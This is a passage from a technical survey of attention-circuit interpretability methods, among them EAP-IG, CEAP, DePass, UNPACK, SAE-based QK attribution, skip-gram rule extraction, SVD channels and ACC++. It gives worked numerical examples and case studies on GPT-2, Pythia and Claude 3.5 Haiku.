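| Score 12 only | 0.0006 |
| Score 2 only | 2.4 |
| Average of scores 12 and 2 | 1.2 |
| Average of scores 12, 10, 8, 6 and 4 | 0.32 |
| Average of ten scores, from 12 down to 3 | 0.45 |
| Exact recalculation | 0.58 |

The estimate approaches the true value as the number of steps grows. Unlike the fix in AtP*, the averaging also covers every later softmax and MLP, so it can detect an upstream writer that acts through a saturated head. Each step requires another round of passes.

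In a real model the score doesn't fall evenly, because an attention score can jump even when the inputs are blended smoothly. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) shows that EAP-IG in effect gives every step equal weight, however far the score moved during it. Suppose the first of five steps takes the score from 12 to 4, and the other four lower it by 0.5 each. Four of the five slopes come from the steep part of the curve, so EAP-IG predicts that the attention weight falls by 1.6, which is impossible because the weight can't fall by more than 1. The paper's proposed method, CEAP, multiplies each slope by the change in score during its own step, and predicts a fall of 0.39 from the same five slopes.

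For a function that adds up separate branches, CEAP provably always ranks the branches in the order of their true patching effects, while EAP-IG may not. The residual stream is such a sum, but this guarantee doesn't extend to the softmax that sets a head's attention weights, because increasing one weight reduces the others.

### Circuits that change with the sample

Better estimates would not settle which circuit to report, because even the exact effects vary. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard patched every connection in GPT-2 Small exactly on each indirect object identification prompt, and found that the same connection's effect varied widely between prompts. EAP added further errors. When a method averages effects over a dataset and keeps only the top connections, small differences in the averages can produce large differences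 in the circuit.

Méloux and colleagues measured how much circuits vary by drawing 100 resamples of each dataset and repeating the whole search on each, in GPT-2 Small and two one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models. They also paraphrased prompts and varied the search settings. They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 50 score 0.33. Nearly every kind of change produced substantially different circuits, and none of the methods they compared was consistently more stable than the others.

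CEAP reduces some of this instability. Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and used each set to search for a circuit. Across four GPT-2 and Pythia models and three tasks, the circuits CEAP found from different sets overlapped at least as much as those EAP-IG found. The gain is modest, and it doesn't show that the circuits are accurate, because a method that missed the same saturated head in every sample could still produce stable circuits.

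Rephrasing a prompt, however, can change its circuit. Wu and colleagues traced a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on which GPT-2 Small had to choose between singular and plural verbs. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. They found the same dependence on templates in Pythia-160M and on two other tasks, which is consistent with the clusters that Franco and colleagues found within indirect object identification. Some of the apparent noise is therefore a real difference in how the model handles the prompts, and averaging over templates combines several mechanisms into one list.

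Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, since nobody can try every template. That seems right for a complete list of connections, but a head can still take part under many templates while reading different information, as head 9.9 does.

*Query Circuits* avoids the task-level average by looking for a circuit for a single prompt, which it builds by pooling paraphrases of that prompt. The results on templates suggest that this works only if the paraphrases have the same meaning and the model uses the same mechanism on all of them. A person reading the paraphrases can judge only whether the meaning is the same.

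### Keeping the attention pattern fixed

*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gains speed in another way, by recording the attention weights and MLP activations from one run and holding them fixed. It splits the vectors in the residual stream into parts, for example one for each input token, and carries each part through the remaining layers separately. With the weights fixed, a head's output is a linear function of what it reads, so the parts add up to the vectors of the ordinary run. Elhage and colleagues froze the attention patterns as a thought experiment, and *DePass* turns that idea into a practical tool.

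On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, DePass could show how much of the answer's logit came from the token "Sally" through the induction head, but not why the head attended to that token. The first "Aunt" gave "Sally" its high score, but DePass would credit that "Aunt" only for content that heads and MLPs carried forward from it. If none of that content reached the output, the credit would be zero, even though replacing the word could shift the head's attention elsewhere.

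The evidence for DePass is fairly good when it is used to trace content. When Hong and colleagues disabled the heads and neurons that DePass ranked highest in Llama-2-7B, accuracy fell more than when they disabled those that attribution patching ranked highest. In another test, they put a false statement before a factual question, which cut the model's accuracy to 10.2 percent. Deleting the words that DePass identified as most misleading raised accuracy to 43.1 percent, while deleting the same number of words chosen by an older method raised it to 25.7 percent. However, the older method did better with two Qwen2 models on a second set of questions.

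Hong and colleagues divide an MLP neuron's output among the parts by a rule they call heuristic and chose because it worked best. Any rule whose shares sum to one would reproduce the total exactly, so an exact total doesn't show that each share is correct. Disabling whole heads can't confirm an account of where they attended, because it mixes QK and OV effects.

### Dividing up the score without gradients

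*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) presents UNPACK, a method that does examine attention scores, without using gradients or interventions. It starts from the answer's logit and works backwards. At each head, it divides the head's credit among the positions the head attended to. It then divides each position's share among the earlier components that wrote there, in proportion to what they contributed to the attention score.

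This procedure still credits components when the softmax is saturated. In the head with a score of 12 for "Sally", each of the two 5-point features would receive 5/12 of the credit for that position, whereas the gradient there is almost zero. But the procedure also credits terms that don't affect the attention pattern. In the earlier example with a score of 4, the constant feature that supplied 1 point would receive a quarter of the credit.

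Chen and colleagues use a separate measure of how strongly one component influences a later layer's attention. This measure handles constants properly because it takes the standard deviation of the component's contributions across positions, which is zero for a constant. The formula for passing credit backwards, however, uses the raw contributions.

The default version also holds the query fixed. It traces what produced the key at "Sally" but not what produced the query at the second "Aunt", so it covers half of the QK circuit. A fuller version adds branches for the query and the value and gives each of the three branches one third of the credit. Because that split is fixed in advance, the method can't show whether a head's attention depended more on its query or its key.

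The fuller version still works much better. On 100 indirect-object prompts in GPT-2 Small, it assigned more credit to the correct name than to the first mention of the other name in 99 percent of cases, compared with 55 to 78 percent for the versions that followed only keys. Because Chen and colleagues added the query and value branches together, the improvement doesn't show how much the query branch contributed.

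Chen and colleagues obtained more direct evidence by starting the trace at a particular head. When they traced the queries of the Name Movers, the highest-ranked earlier head was typically one of the four that Wang and colleagues had found by path patching. For the keys of induction heads, the first previous-token head had a median rank of 3. UNPACK thus recovered known links on both the query and key sides of a QK circuit from ordinary runs. But Chen and colleagues already knew whether to look at the query or the key. Without that knowledge to narrow the search, MLPs and early heads collect large totals because many paths run through them, and ranking components without a prior hypothesis remains an open problem.

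Chen and colleagues also checked their standard-deviation measure against interventions in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They removed a component's output from the input to later attention layers and measured how much the model's predictions worsened. Among components of the same layer, the rank correlation between the measure and the damage averaged 0.72 to 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This is good evidence for using the measure to choose what to test, but it doesn't test QK membership, because the removal changed the queries, keys and values together. Chen and colleagues say that UNPACK shows what the model computed, not what it would do after a change.

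All of these methods have to run again for every prompt. With five steps, EAP-IG needs about 5,000 backward passes for 1,000 pairs of prompts. UNPACK needs one forward pass per prompt, but it then compares every earlier component with every later layer, and that work grows with the square of the number of layers. Chen and colleagues expect models beyond 10 billion parameters to need further shortcuts.

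## Explaining attention scores by pairs of features

UNPACK can trace an attention score back to the heads and MLPs that wrote the query and the key, but a single head or MLP may write many features. Kamath and colleagues instead split the score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the query position and one at the key position. Their method, QK attribution, needs only one run of the model, without interventions, once an SAE has been trained on the vectors the head reads.

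### Multiplying out the score

The SAE rewrites the residual stream at each position as a sum of active features, a constant and an error:

x_i = Σ_p a_p f_p + b + e_i

x_j = Σ_q a_q f_q + b + e_j

Here *p* runs over the features active at the query position and *q* over those active at the key position. The constant b is the same at every position, and e_i and e_j are the SAE's errors. Putting both sums into the formula for the score gives

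score(i, j) × √d_head = Σ_p Σ_q a_p a_q (f_pᵀ W_QK f_q) + Σ_p a_p (f_pᵀ W_QK b) + Σ_q a_q (bᵀ W_QK f_q) + bᵀ W_QK b + error terms

where the error terms are all the products that contain e_i or e_j. Each feature pair contributes a product of three numbers. Two are activations, which depend on the prompt. The third is a match strength, which depends only on the head's weights and the two feature directions. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) derives the same expansion without the error terms, and uses the match strengths to describe features without running any text.

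With 50 active features at each position, the expansion has 52 × 52 = 2,704 terms, of which 2,500 are feature pairs. Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size and interpret the largest ones using each feature's label. The grid below shows a small invented example in which "Sally" again gets a score of 4. Each cell is one term, already divided by √d_head.

| Query side | Key: "name of aunt or uncle" | Key: "first name" | Key: constant | Key: error |
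|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Aunt" feature | 3.0 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Constant | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Error | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.2 |

A short explanation based on the two largest terms would be that the head matches aunts with aunts' names and favours first names whatever the query contains. The column for the key-side constant is the same for every key, so the softmax cancels it.

With the normalisation divisor held at its recorded value, the terms add up to 4 for any SAE, because the error is defined as whatever the features and the constant leave out. Even an SAE with random features would give the right total, with most of the score in its error terms. The model fixes the two residual vectors, W_QK and the total, but how the total splits into terms depends on the SAE. For example, a larger SAE might replace "first name" with separate features for individual names, and an SAE that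 merged the two key features would give one term of 2.6 instead of separate terms of 3.0 and −0.4.

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had already used this expansion on GPT-2 Small, with a different set of features, in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*. They trained a separate dictionary for each component that writes to the residual stream, so every term also shows which layers wrote its two features. For the MLPs they used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. This version of the expansion has a separate error for each upstream component, instead of one per position.

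One example text contained "WebM" twice, which the tokenizer splits into "Web" and "M". An induction head in layer 5 attended from the second "Web" to the first "M". The largest terms in the attention score paired a "Web" feature in the query with a "previous token was Web" feature in the key, and the key feature came mainly from a previous-token head in layer 2. These features match the textbook two-step induction mechanism. A head in layer 1, by contrast, attended to square brackets whatever the current token was, mainly because a constant on the query side matched bracket features in the keys.

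On indirect object identification, Ge and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small uses different features for the two orders of the names. Franco and colleagues later found the same by another method. This agreement gives the finding some needed support, because Ge and colleagues did not intervene on the model. They checked their circuits by adding up the selected features' contributions to the answer while the attention patterns stayed fixed. This check avoids the problem of other heads compensating, but it can't test an explanation of the patterns themselves.

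### Finding the heads worth explaining

GPT-2 Small computes 727,200 attention scores on a 100-token prompt, and most of them are irrelevant to the answer. To choose which scores to explain, Kamath and colleagues start from an attribution graph, a diagram of the model's computation on one prompt. Its nodes are active features, and its edges show how much each feature contributes to later ones. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced these graphs using a replacement model, which has transcoders in place of the MLPs.

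The original graphs treated attention patterns as given. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) had done the same in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, tracing only what attention heads copy. For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a graph built this way had a strong edge from "Sally" in the text to "Sally" as the answer. This edge shows that the model copied the name, but not why its heads attended to it.

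To connect an edge with particular heads, Kamath and colleagues compute each head's loading, its share of the edge. For a source feature *s* at position *j* and a target feature *t* at position *i*, one layer later, the loading of head *h* is

loading(h) = a_s a_t (f_tᵀ W_OV f_s) × attention(i, j)

with W_OV and the attention weight taken from head *h*. Suppose the two activations multiply to 6. A head that turns *s* into *t* with strength 0.1 and puts 0.84 of its attention on *j* has a loading of 0.50. A head with a strength of 0.5 but only 0.02 of its attention on *j* has a loading of 0.06. The second head would be the better copier, but it hardly looks at the source. For heads with high loadings, the researchers then list the feature pairs behind the attention score.

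The formula requires the edge to cross a single attention layer. In the original graphs, two connected features could be many layers apart, and information could pass through several heads in sequence between them. If each layer has 12 heads and information can also skip the layer, there are 13⁵ = 371,293 routes through five layers, not counting the different token positions along each route. Separating the contributions of all these routes is impractical.

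Kamath and colleagues avoided the problem by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between features in adjacent layers. An edge can then pass through several heads in parallel, but not through a chain of heads. They had also tried SAEs on each attention layer's output, and the multitoken transcoders of Jermyn and colleagues, whose features each come with a learned mixture of heads. In both cases, errors built up from layer to layer until they dominated the attributions. With residual-stream SAEs, however, edges that pass through an MLP are no longer linear, so an attribution may hold only very close to the prompt being studied.

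Researchers outside Anthropic can also trace attention in an open model. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs built by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University for Qwen3-1.7B, which include interpretable attention units alongside the transcoders.

### Mechanisms in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A large term may not affect the attention pattern or the answer, so Kamath and colleagues used attribution only to propose mechanisms in the case studies on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They then tested several by steering, which means scaling a feature up or down while the model runs.

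| Prompt | Match suggested by the attributions | Steering test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "… Aunt Sally … Aunt" | Names of aunts and uncles, and names in general | Reduce the aunt-or-uncle features at "Sally" | Generic aunt names instead of "Sally" |
| "… Aunt Mary Sue … Aunt Mary" | "Mary" with "token after Mary", plus aunt-or-uncle names | None reported | – |
| The opposite of "petit", in French | "Opposite" features in the query, "adjective" features in the key | Reduce the "opposite" features | Words for "small" instead of "grand" |
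| A multiple-choice question | "Correct answer" features in the key | Move "correct answer" features between options | Supported the mechanism |
| "The color of a banana is yellow?" | Colour in the query with "banana" in the key | Replace "yellow" with "red" in the query | "Yes" became "No" |

Even for "Aunt Sally", the steering tested only half of the mechanism, the heads that pick out "Sally". The evidence for the earlier step, in which other heads mark "Sally" as following "Aunt", comes from attributions. Kamath and colleagues also didn't account for position. If a text mentions several people with titles, a name should presumably attend to the nearest title before it, but the feature pairs they describe don't explain how the head would do this.

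The "Aunt Mary Sue" prompt shows why one feature pair may not be enough to describe a head. Suppose its two matches add 3 and 2 points:

| Query feature | Key: "token after Mary" | Key: "name of aunt or uncle" |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 3 | 0 |
| "Name of aunt or uncle" | 0 | 2 |

If the head compared the two positions along only one direction on each side, each cell would be a number for its row times a number for its column, and the two diagonals would have equal products. Here the products are 3 × 2 = 6 and 0 × 0 = 0, so the head must use at least two directions on each side. These numbers are invented, but Kamath and colleagues did find two strong matches with only weak cross terms. They call even this two-match account a dramatic oversimplification, because several other matches also contributed.

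For the French prompt, the researchers had suspected that certain heads turn a meaning into its opposite, but they hadn't known what made those heads active. Reducing the query's "opposite" features led the model to predict "petit" itself and synonyms such as "faible". Reducing the key's "adjective" features had a similar but smaller effect. This suggests that the word "contraire" acts partly by influencing where the heads attend.

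The multiple-choice question asked when World War II ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865. The original graph had an edge from "B" in the text to the answer "B", which explained very little. QK attribution showed that some heads attend to options with "correct answer" features. Part of the match came from the constant on the query side, so these heads always favor correct answers. Another part came from query features that signal that a multiple-choice answer is due, which strengthen the preference. In the tests, Kamath and colleagues reduced the "correct answer" features on option B and in some cases also added them to A or C.

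This leaves open how the model works out that 1945 is correct. In the graph, features for 1945 as the end of the war appeared to combine with features from the question, but error terms hid most of what arrived from other positions. Kamath and colleagues could not trace the mechanism further.

### Checking whether a banana is yellow

The most informative case is a yes-or-no question about the colour of a banana. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when the colour in the prompt is yellow and "No" when it is red. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence for the expected mechanism, in which the model recalls the colour of bananas and compares it with the colour in the prompt.

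Kamath and colleagues traced "Yes" back to a feature for plausible properties of things, and "No" to a feature for discordant statements. Both features drew on much the same noun and banana features at "banana", so the heads that carried this information, rather than the inputs, explained the difference between the prompts. A group they call concordance heads carried it in the yellow prompt, and another group, the discordance heads, carried it in the red one.

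The feature pair "yellow" and "banana" raised the concordance heads' scores and lowered the discordance heads' scores. The pair "red" and "banana" had the opposite effect on both. The heads seem to use their QK circuits to check whether two things go together, and whether a head attends to "banana" depends on the result.

To test this, Kamath and colleagues changed only the queries of these heads on the yellow prompt, raising a "red" feature and lowering a "yellow" one. Moderate steering was enough to make the concordance heads attend less to "banana" and the discordance heads attend more, and to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". The two groups shifted in the opposite directions expected from the attributions, which is better evidence than a changed answer alone. A feature that promoted "No" by some other route would not produce those shifts. Still, a query with "red" added at the word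 "yellow" may not occur when the model processes natural text. Adding an unrelated feature at the same strength would help to show whether the colour or the disturbance itself was responsible.

Scaling the output of even one head from either group could also flip the answer, and scaling several together had a stronger effect. This shows that the heads' outputs affect the answer, but it does not test where the heads attend. Changing "No" to "Yes" with the concordance heads took stronger scaling than changing "Yes" to "No" with the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several checks must succeed before the model accepts a statement, while a single failure may be enough for it to reject one.

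The same heads distinguished "18+5=23?" from "18+6=23?". The query at "23" carried a feature for numbers that go up in steps of five. Pairing this feature with "5" raised the concordance heads' scores and lowered the discordance heads' scores, while pairing it with "6" did the reverse. Again, there was no clear sign that the model first worked out the sum. For this prompt, however, the evidence is limited to attention patterns and attributions and doesn't include the steering test.

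### Where the attributions stop

Because QK attribution explains scores but not the softmax, researchers still have to search by hand for negative terms that lower a competing score. Comparing matched prompts can make the search easier. In the banana example, changing one word revealed terms that lowered each group's scores, which might have been hard to spot among thousands of others in a list for the yellow prompt alone.

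The method also requires a lot of computation before anyone can analyze the first prompt. Ge and colleagues trained 36 SAEs on the attention outputs and residual stream of GPT-2 Small, a model with 12 layers, and report that each took 20 hours on one Nvidia A100. The SAEs alone would therefore take 720 hours, or 30 days, on a single A100, and they trained transcoders as well. Once the SAEs exist, each prompt needs little computation, but someone still has to read the features and judge whether they make sense.

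Steering then requires some interventions, but attribution makes it practical on a large model by reducing thousands of candidates to a handful. The Haiku studies don't report success rates over hundreds of prompts, unlike the image experiments of Gandikota and colleagues.

### From feature pairs to rules

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, tried to describe what heads do on text in general. They trained an SAE with 2,048 features on the output of each head in GPT-2 Small, and aimed to predict when each of these features is active from features in the head's input. For the input features, they used existing SAEs with 24,576 features.

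That allows about 604 million combinations of a query feature and a key feature. For each output feature, Friedman and colleagues narrowed these down in three steps:

1. Find the 100 key features that would raise the output feature most if the head attended to them. This step uses the head's value weights.
2. For each of these, find the 100 query features with the highest match strength under W_QK, which leaves 10,000 pairs.
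3. Rank the pairs, either by multiplying their two strengths or by using gradients on sample texts, and keep the best.

Each remaining pair is a skip-gram rule, which predicts that the output feature will be active when one feature follows another, with any text in between. One feature in a first-layer head is active at "then" after an "If", and a single pair explains most of its behaviour. Another responds to many words about vehicles and driving, and explaining it takes a longer list of pairs.

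Friedman and colleagues report that about 100 rules describe a majority of the features well. The rules work best in early layers. In later layers, predictions are less accurate and need more rules, and the rules are harder to interpret because their inputs are no longer single tokens. Choosing pairs by gradient identifies more of the active cases with fewer rules, but produces more false positives.

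The test behind these results was fairly easy. For each output feature, the rules had to separate the texts that activated it most from random texts that didn't activate it at all. Random texts rarely contain near misses, such as an "If" and a "then" that don't activate the feature. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that this favours rules that are too broad. They also counted a set of rules as perfectly precise if it never predicted activity. And a correct prediction doesn't show that the head attended for the stated reason, because the rules depend only on which features are present.

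Skip-gram rules also ignore competition between keys, which is why Friedman and colleagues added absence rules. One first-layer feature is normally active at "com" when "://" comes earlier, as in a web address, but not if the address contains "twitter". "twitter" matches "com" more strongly than "://" does (0.097 compared with 0.079), so it draws attention away from "://". The information the head copies from "twitter" lowers the feature only slightly (−0.007, compared with +0.119 for "://"), so the suppression seems to come mostly from the shift in attention.

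Friedman and colleagues report in one place that over a quarter of first-layer features have such a distractor, and in another that over a third do. The share rises in later layers. Between 5 and 25 percent of the texts that fit a skip-gram rule also contained the distractor, and the feature was less active on average on those that did.

They tested this for features in the first layer by adding the distracting word to the start of a text one to four times. The output feature became weaker with each copy. This test is easy to run because it changes only the text, and every activation in the model is one that some text produces. But any added word can take some attention, and it moves the other words to later positions. Adding neutral words instead would show how much of the drop was due to the distractor itself.

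Counting rules are rarer in their results. For example, a first-layer feature in head 0.10 tends to be more active when "games" occurs several times. Here the head spreads its attention over many positions, so no single pair of positions explains its output.

The search for rules also assumes that a head copies the same feature that attracts its attention. This assumption fails for a head that finds the previous token by position and copies whether that token was an adjective. Even a rule supported by clear feature pairs can fail on new text, as Luger and colleagues found with the head that links the two parts of a year but stops at 1986.

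### Training features so that few pairs matter

The studies above searched for pairs among features trained to reconstruct whole vectors. Wynroe and Sharkey (2024), in *Decomposing the QK Circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained features to reconstruct the attention pattern instead. Much of the variation in queries and keys affects only scores that are too low to matter after the softmax, and a dictionary trained to reconstruct whole queries and keys uses much of its capacity on that variation.

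They trained two dictionaries of 2,400 features each, one for queries and one for keys, on layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 Small. They trained these mainly to reproduce the attention patterns of all 12 heads in a layer. They then listed how strongly each query feature matches each key feature in each head, which gives about 69 million entries (2,400 × 2,400 × 12). A second round of training set as many of these entries as possible to zero while keeping the patterns accurate. Between 25,000 and 51,000 entries remained, less than 0.1 percent of the total.

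To check the result, Wynroe and Sharkey replaced the true attention patterns with the reconstructed ones while the model ran. This recovered almost all the performance lost when they removed the patterns altogether. Because the intervention tests the whole set of pairs at once, it supports the claim that the set is sufficient, but it doesn't show that any particular pair is necessary. The test is also less demanding than it sounds, because removing one layer's patterns reduced performance relatively little.

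Some of the surviving pairs made sense. In layer 10, a key feature for names matched one query feature that was active on prepositions and conjunctions, and another that was active on titles. Wynroe and Sharkey suggest that heads which appear redundant because they all attend to names may specialise in doing so for different query features. Another query feature, active on a large share of tokens, matched the marker at the start of the text. Heads often attend to that marker when there is nothing useful to copy, so the feature may switch the head off. Many other features and pairs remained hard to interpret.

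Between 80 and 95 percent of the features in both dictionaries stopped activating during training. Wynroe and Sharkey take this partly as a sign that a layer's QK circuits use few features, but they also suspect their training could have been better. In a less careful comparison, ordinary dictionaries needed about 16,000 features to reproduce the patterns equally well.

The final table is small, but the second round of training has to start with every possible pair of features, and the number of pairs grows with the product of the two dictionary sizes. With 24,576 features on each side, as in the input SAEs of Friedman and colleagues, a single layer of GPT-2 Small would start with about 7.2 billion entries. Wynroe and Sharkey did not have enough results from other models to estimate how large the dictionaries would need to be, and they name this as a possible obstacle to scaling.

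## Finding the few directions a head reads

A dictionary of 24,576 features is far larger than one head in GPT-2 Small can use, because at most 64 independent directions on the query side and 64 on the key side can affect the head's scores. Researchers can look for features among those directions without training an SAE, either by taking the directions from the head's weights or by comparing queries and keys on matched prompts.

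### A QK matrix as a set of channels

The singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple pieces. For a QK matrix it gives

W_QK = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

with at most d_head pieces. Each u is a query-side direction of length 1, each v is a key-side direction of length 1, and each σ, called a singular value, is a positive number that sets the strength of the pair. The u's are all perpendicular to one another, and so are the v's. The attention score becomes

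score(i, j) = Σ_k σ_k (x_i · u_k)(v_k · x_j) / √d_head

Each term is a channel. It adds to the score when the vector at the query position extends along u_k and the vector at the key position extends along v_k. Here is an invented split of the score of 4 for "Sally", with the singular values already divided by √d_head:

| Channel | Query along u | Singular value | Key along v | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
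| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 2 | −1.0 | 0.8 | −1.0 | 0.8 |
| Other 62 together | | | | 0.2 |

Splitting a score by feature pairs can produce thousands of terms, because any query feature can interact with any key feature. Splitting it by singular directions produces only 64, because each uᵢ interacts only with its matching vᵢ.

This decomposition works for any matrix, including a random one, so it doesn't show that the channels are meaningful. Channel 1 might match aunts with the names of aunts, or its directions might be arbitrary mixtures of many features. The decomposition helps explain a head only if training tends to give features their own channels.

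### Why a channel might match a feature

In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) argue that training aligns a head's singular vectors with features. Suppose a head should attend whenever the query contains one particular feature and the key contains another. Training raises the score for that combination and lowers it for others. Both pressures favour a single-channel matrix that responds only to this pair.

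They also derive which way the channel points. Let f be the query feature, and add up the products of every query-side feature with itself:

S = f₁f₁ᵀ + f₂f₂ᵀ + …

This matrix, S, measures how concentrated the features are along each direction. After training, the channel's query-side direction is proportional to S⁻¹f, and the key-side direction follows the same rule. If the features are spread evenly, S is the same in all directions and the channel points exactly along f.

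If the other features are not spread evenly across directions, the channel tilts away from the directions where they are concentrated. Take f = (0.8, 0.6), and suppose S is 1 along the first axis and 4 along the second. Then S⁻¹f is (0.8, 0.15), whose cosine similarity with f is 0.90. The channel detects the feature well because it avoids picking up the others, but it does not point exactly in the feature's own direction.

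The proof assumes more than this summary suggests. When features outnumber dimensions, generally no matrix can detect one pair perfectly, so the proof has the head imitate the attention produced by another matrix that already contains these tilted directions. It then shows that the head can imitate this attention best only by using that same matrix.

The toy experiments don't have this problem, because Franco and colleagues trained a small network in which they could observe both the features and the singular directions. It stored 20 features in 10 dimensions, and each token's vector was the sum of the features present. Training rewarded the network for recovering the features from the vector and for attending to the right feature pair. The trained head had one large singular value, and its channel pointed along the two features in that pair. A larger network had 100 features in 50 dimensions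 and 20 pairs to match, each with a different target strength. Each pair got its own channel, in order of strength.

Twenty features can line up with twenty perpendicular directions only if they are perpendicular themselves. Training made them perpendicular because overlapping features are harder to recover. The toy network had only one head, but in a real model many heads may read the same feature, and training cannot arrange the features to suit just one of them.

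Alignment should fail, or at least weaken, in several situations:

- *Some directions are crowded.* A second theorem guarantees approximate alignment if a measure of crowding is well below 0.5. For SAE features in GPT-2 Small, the same measure ranges from 10 to 55 depending on the layer.
- *The head matches more pairs than it has dimensions.* In a toy head with 5 dimensions and up to 10 pairs, the strongest pairs kept their own channels and the weakest shared the last one. The head could not tell those apart, and could match a query feature from one pair with a key feature from another.
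- *Two pairs are equally strong.* Rotating both query directions, and both key directions by the same angle, then leaves the matrix unchanged, so nothing singles out the features. The toy experiments with several pairs always gave them different strengths and so did not test this.

To see how much crowding matters, Franco and colleagues fixed the toy features in place, distorted them over the range seen in GPT-2, and trained only the head. The average cosine similarity between a feature and the closest singular direction stayed above 0.75. But the toy head had ten singular directions in a ten-dimensional space, so even a random direction would have a similarity of about 0.6 with the closest one. Multiplying the singular directions by S undoes the tilt and improved the match considerably, but calculating S requires knowing the features.

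### Signs of alignment in real models

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of alignment instead. If a few features cause a head to attend to a token, and each has its own channel, then a few channels should supply most of that token's lead over the others. They defined the lead as the token's score minus the other tokens' average score.

In Pythia-160M, they examined heads that earlier work had linked to indirect object identification. One to four of a head's 64 channels were typically enough to account for the lead. The number fell during training, much as it did in the toy network. When they randomly rotated the singular directions but kept the singular values, the contributions were no longer concentrated in a few channels, so a few large singular values cannot explain the result. In GPT-2 Small, they found similarly small numbers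 for most of the heads they examined, over 128 prompts.

The count can make a score look simpler than it is. If four channels contribute 5, 3, −2 and −2, the lead is 4, and the first channel alone is enough to account for it even though the others are large. A separate measure of concentration, which ignores signs, followed the same trend during training, so cancellation probably doesn't fully explain the trend.

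The channels that mattered were often among those with the smallest singular values. People often use the SVD to keep only the few components with the largest singular values. Doing that to a head could remove the channel that explains why it attended to a token.

These results are good evidence that singular directions are better units than arbitrary ones, but they don't show that each channel carries a single feature. Franco and colleagues suggest that some channels in real models might line up with directions shared by many features.

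### Tracing a circuit with ACC++

ACC++, the procedure that decides membership by removing contributions until a head stops attending, uses these channels to trace a whole circuit. Franco and colleagues run the model once, record its internal values, and work backwards from the answer:

1. Find the components whose outputs directly raise the answer's logit. For "Aunt Sally", one of them would be the induction head that copies the name.
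2. Take such a head and a pair of positions with high attention, here the second "Aunt" and "Sally".
3. List the candidates at the query position. Each one is what a single earlier component wrote along one of the head's query-side singular directions.
4. Calculate what each candidate adds to the score of every key, not only "Sally".
5. Rank the candidates and remove them, starting from the top, until the attention on "Sally" falls below the threshold.
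6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for the key side.
7. Record each removed candidate as a connection from the component that wrote it. If that component is an attention head, go back to step 2 and ask why it attended where it did.

A head in the last layer of GPT-2 Small has 144 earlier components, counting the initial embedding. Pairing each component with each of 64 directions gives 9,216 candidates on each side. Testing them all by intervention would take thousands of runs for one head and one pair of positions, whereas ACC++ needs only arithmetic on the recorded values.

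The ranking in step 5 uses integrated gradients, as EAP-IG does, but along a path inside a single head. The path starts with all the head's scores at zero, so every key gets equal attention, and raises them proportionally to their true values. ACC++ averages each candidate's effect over 64 steps along the path, using the exact slope of the softmax.

Integrated gradients solves the problem of saturated attention. For the head with scores of 12, 2 and 1, the slope at the final scores gives each of the two 5-point features an effect of 0.0003. Integrated gradients gives each an effect of 0.32, out of a rise in attention from 0.33 to almost 1.

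The method also credits a candidate for lowering a rival's score, but the ranking is only an estimate. Suppose the scores are again 4, 2 and 1, an aunt match adds 3 points to "Sally", and another term takes 4 points from the place name. Integrated gradients gives the aunt match 0.64 and the other term 0.52. But removing the aunt match lowers the attention on "Sally" to 0.21, while removing the other term lowers it to 0.12, so the ranking is wrong. With a threshold of 0.5, ACC++ would remove the aunt match and stop, leaving the more important term out of the circuit.

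### Smaller circuits

Franco and Crovella published ACC++'s predecessor, attention-causal communication (ACC), in 2025. ACC selected components and directions separately, so if it selected four components and three directions, it included all twelve combinations. If only four of those matter, ACC++ can keep just those four. Most of the contributions ACC++ selects lie along a single singular direction. It also drops ACC's linear substitute for the softmax.

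Franco and colleagues compared the two on indirect object identification, choosing a pronoun to match a name, and completing a range of years with a later year. A node in these circuits is a component at particular positions, so a circuit can have more nodes than the model has components.

| Task | Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Connections, ACC | Connections, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
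| Indirect object | Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 Small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Indirect object | Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Pronoun | Gemma-2 2B | 121 | 8 | 806 | 7 |
| Pronoun | GPT-2 Small | 114 | 27 | 263 | 28 |
| Pronoun | Pythia-160M | 63 | 33 | 132 | 52 |
| Later year | GPT-2 Small | 176 | 45 | 594 | 81 |
| Later year | Pythia-160M | 78 | 43 | 177 | 88 |

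The number of nodes fell by 38 to 93 percent, and the number of connections fell by at least half. A person could read the pronoun circuit in Gemma in a few minutes.

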